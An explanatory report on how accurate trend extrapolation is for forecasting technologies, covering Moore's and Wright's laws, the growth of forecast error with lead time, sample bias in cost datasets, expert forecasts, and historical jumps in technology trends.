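# How reliable is trend extrapolation for forecasting fast-moving technologies?

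## What does extrapolating a trend assume?

Trend extrapolation is the practice of forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern in its past values. Firms use it to decide how much stock to order, and demographers use it to project populations. The best-known case in technology is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. In *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, Armstrong (2001) uses "pure extrapolation" only for forecasts based solely on past values of the quantity. Such forecasts are cheap and require no theory of why the quantity changes. A firm that stocks 50,000 items and forecasts demand for each of the next ten weeks, every week, needs 26 million forecasts a year, too many to think through individually.

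Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) now rely a good deal on trend extrapolation. Research organisations such as Epoch AI and METR measure how fast AI systems improve and then extend the curves. METR, for instance, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Government officials, investors and the heads of laboratories have plans that depend on these projections. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that these people are already making decisions based on immature methods. Language models mostly drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and RAND staff checked it.

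Extrapolating a trend assumes that the environment will keep changing in the way it has been changing, not that it will stay the same, as the statistician Rob Hyndman explains in an R-bloggers post, *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* For example, the forecaster assumes that a volatile business will stay volatile and that an economy with a history of booms and busts will have more of them.

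The forecaster must still choose which "way" of changing to continue. Suppose a firm sold 100 units last year and 200 this year. If sales grow by a constant amount, they will reach 700 five years from now. If they grow by a constant factor, they will reach 6,400. Both rules fit the two known figures. Armstrong holds that constant factors usually describe economic behaviour better, though he advises caution in using them for distant dates. He is much more suspicious of extrapolating acceleration, which means assuming that the growth rate itself will keep rising. In the eight studies he reviewed, allowing for acceleration improved accuracy once and worsened it five times. He concedes that none of the eight covered situations where one would expect it to help.

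### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. On an ordinary chart, it looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to tell whether the growth rate has risen or stayed the same. A logarithmic scale solves this problem because equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. Its fourth column gives the base-10 logarithm, which is the power to which 10 must be raised to get the value.

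| Year | Value | Gain in value | Logarithm of value | Gain in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The value gains more each year than the year before, while the logarithm gains 0.30 every time. A line that rises by the same amount in every period is a straight line. In symbols, if a quantity starts at x₀ and multiplies by a factor g each year, then after t years

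x = x₀ · gᵗ, and therefore log x = log x₀ + t · log g.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope log g. A steeper line means a larger growth factor, and a bend means the growth factor has changed. For a falling quantity, g is below 1. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. That makes g about 0.9, so the cost halves every six or seven years.

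People often describe exponential growth by its doubling time, the time that the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is D months, a year contains 12/D doublings, so the yearly growth factor is

g = 2^(12/D), and in the other direction D = 12 · log 2 / log g.

A doubling time of 7 months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year. Converting that annual factor back to a doubling time gives 12 × log 2 / log 3.3, or about 7 months.

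| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| 12 months | 2× | 8× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
| 4 months | 8× | 512× |

The top row is Moore's law, which amounts to growth of about 40% a year. The bottom two rows have doubling times only three months apart (7 and 4 months), but after three years the quantities they describe differ by a factor of nearly fifteen.

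### Lead time

The lead time of a forecast is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. Extrapolating a trend without considering lead time can produce absurd forecasts, which Armstrong illustrates with a joke from Mark Twain. Twain noted that the lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years, and deduced that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long. Over ten years, the same rate predicts a loss of about fourteen miles, which is not absurd.

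More plausible forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Armstrong reports a study of 261 series of telecommunications data in which one standard method had an average error of 1.5% one month ahead and 25% eighteen months ahead. When the researchers re-estimated the method's settings as new data came in, the eighteen-month error fell to 19.5%, still far above the one-month error.

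### Three assumptions

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend assumes that the process behind the data will continue, that the data give a good enough estimate of its past rate, and that the plotted quantity represents what the forecaster cares about. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

Extrapolation assumes that the process behind the data will continue, and hospital admissions show how that assumption can fail. *Why does forecasting fail?*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives the example of emergency departments. Admissions follow regular daily and yearly patterns, and managers have long records of them, so good forecasters could predict them accurately. When COVID-19 arrived, the patterns changed and the old records became a much poorer guide. Forecasts could fail without any mistake in the arithmetic, and more years of the same records would not have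 prepared the forecasters. Statisticians call a stricter version of this assumption stationarity, which means that the statistical properties of a process do not change over time. Armstrong doubts that the data alone can reveal whether a trend is about to change, and thinks forecasters should ask people who know what causes the quantity to vary.

American petrol prices show how a trend's rate can be badly estimated. A forecaster who plotted the pump price from 1962 to 1981 would have seen a steeply rising line. Armstrong attributes most of the rise before 1979 to inflation, and the surge of the next three years to collusion among oil producers. A rate fitted to those years, or to prices not corrected for inflation, would have greatly overestimated the trend in real prices. The same history could also be described as a process that changed when the collusion began and changed again when it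 weakened. A temporary disturbance and a new trend can look the same while they are happening, so a forecaster who has only the price series may be unable to tell which assumption is likely to fail.

An error in the estimated rate matters more as the lead time grows. Farmer and Lafond split a forecast's error on a logarithmic scale into two parts, the error in the estimated rate multiplied by the lead time and the sum of the random shocks that arrive in the meantime. A small error in the rate therefore has little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for twenty years ahead. Short records make such errors likely. Armstrong considers fewer than five observations risky, and he cites work on U.S. population forecasts in which accuracy improved as the record lengthened to ten years and, for most states, only slightly after that. Inaccurate records can also cause large errors.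 Armstrong gives an example from the planner William Alonso in which the forecaster understands population growth perfectly and knows the present population to within 1%. The forecast of the change over two periods is still uncertain by 37% in either direction, because a 1% error in the total population is large relative to the change.

The last assumption is that the plotted quantity measures what the forecaster wants to know, and the chart doesn't show when this is false. In Armstrong's example, analysts who define poverty in the United States by income conclude that the number of poor people is rising, while those who define it by consumption conclude that it is falling. Both groups may have estimated their trends correctly, and both trends may continue. Someone who wants to know whether life is getting harder for the poor still has to decide which trend, if either, answers that question.

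Technologies raise the same difficulty because products change while their names stay the same. Farmer and Lafond describe this as the problem of finding invariant units. Electricity is a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same in every decade, although its price has come to include the cost of cleaner and safer generation. Televisions have improved so much that prices from two distant dates are hardly for the same product, so a trend in those prices understates the progress. A measure can also stop reflecting what it was meant to track because people try to improve the measure itself. Sarma and colleagues count this tendency, known as Goodhart's law, among the main risks in extrapolating the test scores of AI systems.

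### Hindcasts

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on old data, so there is no need to wait years for the results. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only the data up to that date, and compares its forecasts with what followed. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies. Each time, they used six years of data to forecast the later years on record, then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated the process.

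A close fit between a trend line and past data makes forecasters too confident about new data. Armstrong describes a study by Williams and Goodman, who forecast telephone sales in three Michigan cities and gave each forecast a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true figure 81% of the time when they derived them from the fit to past data, and 95% of the time when they used the errors of their own earlier forecasts.

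A hindcast can still make a method look better than it is if the tester already knows how things turned out. Armstrong, for example, drew a straight line from the 1981 petrol price back to the long-run trend, which it was to rejoin in 1987, and this forecast did well for the years up to 1997. He denies that hindsight helped him, and he can point to Julian Simon, who predicted in 1981 that the real prices of all natural resources would keep falling. But the six years Armstrong allowed for the return to trend came from research that he and a colleague published in 1992, which a forecaster in 1981 could not have consulted. The result is some evidence for the method, but weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the time would be.

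A hindcast also cannot test whether a trend in one quantity reflects other changes in the technology, because it compares that quantity only with its own later values. A hindcast of television prices could be right every year without showing how much better the sets had become.

### Trends against time and trends against inputs

The trends discussed so far plot progress against time. With Moore's law, for example, the forecaster picks a date and reads off a value. Forecasters can instead plot progress against something that people put into a technology, such as money, research effort or accumulated production. The classic example is Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 paper and holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The equivalents in AI, called scaling laws, relate a model's performance to the computing power and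 data used to train it.

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially with time, as a generalised Moore's law does. Wright's law has the form p = A · x^(−b), where p is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production, and A and b are constants. If x multiplies by a constant factor h every year, p multiplies by h^(−b) every year, which is also constant. For example, suppose a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Its cost falls by about 11% a year if cumulative production doubles every two years, but by only about 4% a year if it doubles every five years, even though A and b are the same in both cases.

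Extrapolating a trend against time implicitly assumes that inputs will keep growing at their usual pace. Extrapolating against an input, such as production, makes that assumption explicit, but anyone who wants a date must then forecast the input separately. A trend against inputs can also be used to estimate what would happen if a government or firm chose to spend more, which a trend against time cannot show. That use also assumes that production causes costs to fall. Some of the causation may well run the other way, because cheaper goods sell better and so more of them are produced.

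Past data offer limited help in choosing between Moore's and Wright's laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of forecasts from both. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws overestimated or underestimated progress together, and by similar amounts. This is roughly what the algebra implies when production has grown steadily. The choice starts to matter when production growth is about to speed up or slow down, and records of steady growth contain few such cases.

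## How accurate have forecasts from technology trends been?

Most tests of technology forecasts concern unit costs, because these can be compared across products as different as beer and transistors. In the largest tests, costs mostly kept falling at something like their earlier rates, and forecast errors grew with lead time about as fast as a simple formula predicts. The main reason to doubt these results is how the technologies were chosen. Researchers could test only products with long records, and one of the main studies left out products whose costs had not clearly fallen.

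### The two laws as forecasting rules

In its general form, Moore's law makes cost an exponential function of time:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(−at)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and a is the amount by which the natural logarithm of the cost falls each year. When a is small, it is close to the yearly percentage fall in cost. For example, a = 0.10 means the cost falls by 9.5% a year.

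Wright's law, p = A · x^(−b), predicts cost p from cumulative production x instead of time. Cost falls by a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−b), with each doubling of x, and that share differs a great deal between technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* puts b at 0.38 for solar modules, a fall of 23% per doubling, and at 0.07 for wind turbines, a fall of 5%.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

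In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six proposed laws in hindcasts on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so forecasting twice the true cost counts the same as forecasting half of it.

| Law | What the cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
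|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long lead times |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short lead times |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long lead times |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors; dropped from the comparison |

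Moore's law was almost as accurate as Wright's, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The two laws that combined several causes did badly at long lead times, although one of them, Nordhaus's, had fitted past data well. When records are short, an extra parameter tends to fit chance variation in the past data, which then distorts the forecast.

The square root of the error grew linearly with lead time, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster and faster. For example, an error that started at 0.04 would reach 0.20 after ten years and 0.49 after twenty. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The most predictable costs included those of beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium.

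Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too, which makes the two laws equivalent. Sahal showed in 1979 that if the logarithm of cumulative production rises by g a year, b equals a/g. Nagy and colleagues estimated a, b and g separately for each technology and found that b was nearly always close to a/g. For solar modules, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the value of b estimated directly.

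Cumulative production also grows more smoothly than annual production, because one unusual year changes a running total very little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* derives an approximate formula for this smoothing. By that formula, if annual output grows by 10% a year on average, with random ups and downs, the growth of cumulative output is only about 22% as volatile as the growth of annual output. This smoothness makes cumulative production hard to distinguish from a steady trend over time.

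That paper's own comparison of the two laws used the random-walk method described below on 51 technologies. It gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's. So for someone who needs a cost on a given date and expects production to keep growing as usual, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

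### How errors grow with lead time

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through past costs and read their forecasts off it, even when the latest cost was well above or below the line. Their solar forecast consequently begins with an abrupt drop, because prices had recently risen above the trend. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost instead. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift, a series that moves each year by a fixed average step plus a random shock that is never undone:

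y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is negative when costs are falling. The shock n(t) averages zero and has a standard deviation of K, the technology's yearly volatility. A shock in a random walk shifts every later cost too, whereas under a trend line it affects only one year's cost. Forecasts from the random walk were more accurate on average than those from the trend line, especially at short lead times.

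The model gives a formula for the expected error. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and multiplies it by the lead time τ. The two-part error described earlier then becomes:

error = τ · (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up. Each has variance K², so the sum of τ future shocks has variance K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which makes the variance from the misjudged drift K²τ²/m. The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the total is

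variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.15, about the value for solar modules, and m = 10, the variance five years ahead is 0.0225 × (5 + 2.5), or 0.17. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.41, and e^0.41 is about 1.5. The actual cost should therefore fall between the forecast divided by 1.5 and the forecast multiplied by 1.5 about two times in three. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 40), or 1.35, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.2.

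A longer record reduces only the error in the estimated drift. With 33 past changes instead of 10, the factor at twenty years falls from 3.2 to 2.3. Even with an endless record, the factor would be about 2, because future shocks would still accumulate.

### Testing the formula

The formula lets researchers pool forecast errors from technologies that behave very differently. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past yearly changes. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the resulting errors should follow the same distribution for milk and transistors, whether the forecast was for one year or twenty years ahead.

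The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because shocks come in runs. A year of unusually slow progress, for example, tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding to each year's new shock a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. When θ is positive, shocks cancel out less often, which multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) at long lead times and with long records. The value that best matched the observed errors, θ = 0.63, gives a multiplier of 1.9.

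The table applies their full formula to the example with K = 0.15 and m = 10. Multiplying or dividing the forecast by the error factor moves it up or down by one standard error.

| Lead time | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, θ = 0.63 | Share of variance from the estimated drift, independent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 2.4 | 50% |
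| 20 years | 3.2 | 4.7 | 67% |

The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent tests because they overlap heavily. For example, a forecast made in 1970 for 1985 covers mostly the same years as one made in 1971 for 1986. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure and found that the real errors looked like the simulated ones when θ = 0.63.

This success is less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit those same errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and they rejected that value using simulations. The higher value may be making up for something the model leaves out, and they say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, a single value of θ made the predictions match the observed errors at nearly all of the twenty lead times, which would have been unlikely if the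 errors had grown in a very different way.

Older data also proved useful in the tests. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 past changes to 16, errors fell by about as much as the formula predicts for a technology with a constant average rate of progress. If rates had been drifting, the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years ahead, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

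Technologies whose costs fell faster were less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. K would be about 0.10 for a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, and about 0.40 for one whose cost falls by about 40% a year. Five years ahead, with ten past changes and independent shocks, the error factor is 1.3 for the slower technology and 3.0 for the faster one. But the faster technology should also be about 12 times cheaper by then, compared with 1.6 times for the slower one, so a forecast of its cost could be wrong by a factor of three and still be right that the cost would fall a long way.

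### The solar forecast and what followed

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes, a fall of about 10% a year, K = 0.15 and θ = 0.63. Their central forecast for 2030, which assumes the same rate of decline, is about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars. The range around that forecast is so wide that they gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

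They also used the model to estimate when one technology would become cheaper than another. They imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. If its cost falls 10% a year, solar needs about 11 years to close a threefold gap, so it would have an even chance of being cheaper by 2024.

Solar costs have fallen faster than Farmer and Lafond's central forecast. According to Altiorem's summary of a paper by Way and colleagues (2022), they fell by about 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, while energy-economy models had assumed 2.6%. If module prices had fallen by 15% a year from 2013 to 2020, they would have ended about 35% below the central forecast. That is within one standard error, which at seven years is a factor of 1.8. The comparison is rough, because the ten-year average includes three years before the forecast began, but it suggests that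 the trend forecast was much closer than the energy models' assumptions. Some official forecasts of solar's growth also levelled off too early.

Solar prices have not fallen smoothly. Quartz reported that they rose slightly at the start of 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material of most solar cells, had become much more expensive. The random-walk model allows for such setbacks but cannot predict when they will happen.

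### Trend forecasts against expert forecasts

Instead of extrapolating a trend, people who need a cost forecast often ask experts. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that retrospective reviews have found many such forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with actual values too often outside the experts' ranges. The errors go in both directions. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs fell far faster after 2015 than experts had predicted that year. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the 2015 survey had predicted.

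Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts generated from Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data available at various past dates. They checked both sets against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts. Each forecast included a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the actual cost. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the results that quotes the researchers, adds that the models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies.

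Both approaches underestimated progress, however. For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were higher than the costs observed in 2019. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a change across the energy sector caused by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the five misses have a common cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The models' advantage over the experts is also closer to one piece of evidence, because it comes from a single period in a single sector. The researchers warn against concluding that models will do better in most cases.

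Experts may be more useful when forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its future cost. A new technology often has too short a record to show a trend, so Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 how complex a technology's components were and how much its installations had to vary between customers. They then gave it a learning rate typical of older technologies with similar answers, so the method still relies on past trends. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, the resulting cost ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

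*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests whether trend forecasts also hold within individual countries, using Wright's law to give a probability for each possible cost. If the probabilities are right, a tenth of actual costs should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half should fall below its median, and so on. Actual costs tended to be lower than the forecasts, as in the study by Meng and colleagues. The researchers simulated 500 random walks from the same model to see whether chance could explain the difference, and found no significant difference between their forecasts and those of an ideal model. The simulations took later deployment as known, so the result applies only to the link between deployment and cost.

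For wind turbines, one version of the model used global deployment and another used local deployment. Actual costs stayed within the 95% range of both, so the test could not show which was better. In other cases, the choice can change the forecast considerably. In *The structure of technological learning*, forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, differed materially depending on whether experience with one region or design was assumed to lower costs for others, even when the learning rate stayed the same.

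Forecasters must also decide which part of the record to use. *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its central scenario assumes that launched payload keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. The paper starts from that year because a statistical test suggested that progress had accelerated then. Leaving out earlier years will have made the forecast too optimistic if the acceleration proves temporary, but including them would make it too cautious if the acceleration lasts.

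### Which technologies enter the datasets

All of these results depend on which technologies the researchers tested, and technologies that survived and improved are more likely to have usable records. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap, included production figures and kept the same unit throughout. This excluded any product that firms abandoned after six years. Many of the series also came from earlier studies of falling costs, whose writers had reason to choose products that showed the effect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* says that its own data probably have a "strong sample bias". It also attributes the old rule that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production to biased samples.

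Farmer and Lafond also narrowed their sample from 66 technologies to the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they removed include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, along with crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar.

Farmer and Lafond used the full cost record to decide which technologies to remove, which could make extrapolation look more accurate than it was. If a product's cost fell for ten years and then climbed back over the next ten, it would show no significant improvement over the twenty years. It would therefore be removed, along with the bad forecasts that someone would have made in the tenth year. Removing technologies with rising costs need not otherwise favor extrapolation, since a forecaster can continue a rising trend as easily as a falling one. Farmer and Lafond do not report how many of the 13 removed technologies had costs that fell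 and then rose, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The researchers tested whether their results depended on a few technologies. They removed about half of the 53 at random, repeated this 10,000 times and found that the forecast errors grew in the same way, so it is unlikely that a handful of unusual ones produced the result. This test cannot correct for how the 53 were selected, because every random half came from the same set.

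The evidence is also much stronger for established, gradually improving products than for fast-moving ones. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those records end just before the oil shock of 1973, which raised the price of the raw material for many of these chemicals. Only five of the 53 became cheaper by 30% or more a year: transistors, computer memory (DRAM), hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The costs of the other 48 fell by less than 12% a year. The evidence is almost no help in judging which new inventions will start to improve at all.

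### Costs and capabilities

Forecasters often want to know when a technology will do something it cannot yet do at any price, and the cost tests do not answer that question. Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because data were available and because costs are comparable across technologies. A 50% fall in cost means the same for milk as for computer memory, whereas few measures of performance apply to both. The error formula would work on any series that follows a random walk with drift, but the evidence that real series do so, and the value of θ, come almost entirely from costs and prices.

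There is evidence that performance also improves exponentially. Moore's original prediction was about the number of transistors on a chip, and Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found similar growth in other computer hardware. Those studies describe the shape of past trends, which is a weaker test than forecasting later values from earlier ones. Studies covering many decades of computing found that the rate of improvement had risen, so an early forecaster who assumed a constant rate would have predicted too little progress. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

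## How often do technology trends jump or stop?

The error formula for cost forecasts assumes that yearly shocks keep their usual size and that the average rate of progress does not change. Some trends break these assumptions by gaining many years' worth of progress at once (a discontinuity), changing rate permanently (a trend break), or stopping altogether. Very large jumps seem to be rare in any given decade. Lasting changes of rate are at least as common, and they can go unnoticed for a long time.

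### A search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent more than four years looking for jumps in the history of technology to judge whether progress in AI might jump too. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

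jump = (new value − last value) / earlier gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation is done on the logarithms of the values. The group recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a century or more "large". A jump counted as "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

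Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, sorts the results by event, since one invention can cause jumps in several trends.

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Robust jump of more than 100 years | 10 |
| Robust jump of 10 to 100 years | 5 |
| Jump of at least 10 years from an unclear earlier trend | 48 |

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them easier to find in slow trends. If a quantity grows by 1% a year, a sudden improvement of about 10% is a ten-year jump. If it doubles every two years, as transistor counts have, a ten-year jump requires a 32-fold improvement, and a 100-year jump requires a factor of about a million billion. A fast-moving technology could therefore improve suddenly enough to surprise everyone who depends on it without being counted as a jump. The ratings of the best chess programs, for example, never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018,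 though Grace notes that one point in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher chooses for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

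### Two jumps explained

Before 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped because planes could now fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become faster. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. But it could not fly the 1,600 miles or so that a crossing required. Sixteen years of progress in plane speed therefore showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

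A forecaster who had tracked the speed and range of planes separately might have predicted this. Grace makes the same argument about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest plane to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Once the speed of rockets was rising faster than the speed of planes, a large jump in the record was predictable.

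The trend in earlier explosives gave no sign of the jump to nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. By the same measure, the bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They used nuclear fission, which physicists had only recently discovered and which releases far more energy per gram than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers could not start with a weak version and improve it gradually. However, AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, so a forecaster tracking cost might have seen no jump.

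### Why a third of trends is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that people suspected of jumping, so this share does not give the chance of finding such a jump in some other trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It calls the collection "heavily skewed" and treats the results as a loose upper bound. The cost datasets probably have the opposite bias.

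The share of trends that contain a jump also doesn't account for the length of each record. The record of tall structures goes back thousands of years, while the one for image recognition covers only 2010 to 2012, so the first had much more time to contain a jump. Forecasters therefore need a rate per year. Grace puts the average at about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which would mean about a 1% chance of a jump during a ten-year forecast. This rate may be too low for modern technologies, because most of the jumps came after 1800 and long, sparse early records pull the average down.

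Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed to AI Impacts' research, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which its editors had not compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies.

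Sempere's 24% and AI Impacts' 32% measure different things. Sempere did not require numerical data, so he could include technologies with no usable record. But he relied on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps had made him see too many. He guessed that a third of his 12 cases would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' share. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies and found jumps in three. That fits his guess, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Even 8% may be high for technologies in general, since a list of historic inventions over-represents those that changed a great deal.

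### Jumps and changes of rate

After a jump, a forecaster has to decide whether progress will return to its old rate. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a clear example of a jump. Until the 1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. Researchers discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors in 1986, and in 1987 one of these worked at over 90 kelvin. AI Impacts counts this as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by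 5.7 degrees a year, so a forecaster who accepted the new level but kept the old rate would have predicted far too little progress.

Other jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and then Egyptian builders reached 146 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Because a jump may not start a faster trend, AI Impacts usually assumed one only after two surprisingly high points in a row.

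### Airspeed and clock speed

The airspeed record began rising faster in 1956 and has not risen since 1976. By AI Impacts' figures, it rose by 16 miles an hour per year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put it 19 years ahead of the trend. It then rose by 129 miles an hour per year. An American SR-71 set the present record, about 2,190 miles an hour (3,530 km/h), in 1976. Even at the slower, pre-1956 rate, it would have risen another 800 miles an hour by 2026.

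Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the record as the combined result of three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it approached its physical limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the economic and political will to develop a successor was missing. The trend had therefore depended on new kinds of engine arriving in time, as well as on improvements to existing ones. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane that does not count towards this record, flew about twice as fast in 1967. The list of past records did not show where the last engines' limit lay or that no country would pay for the next ones, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the first and a good economist could have predicted the second.

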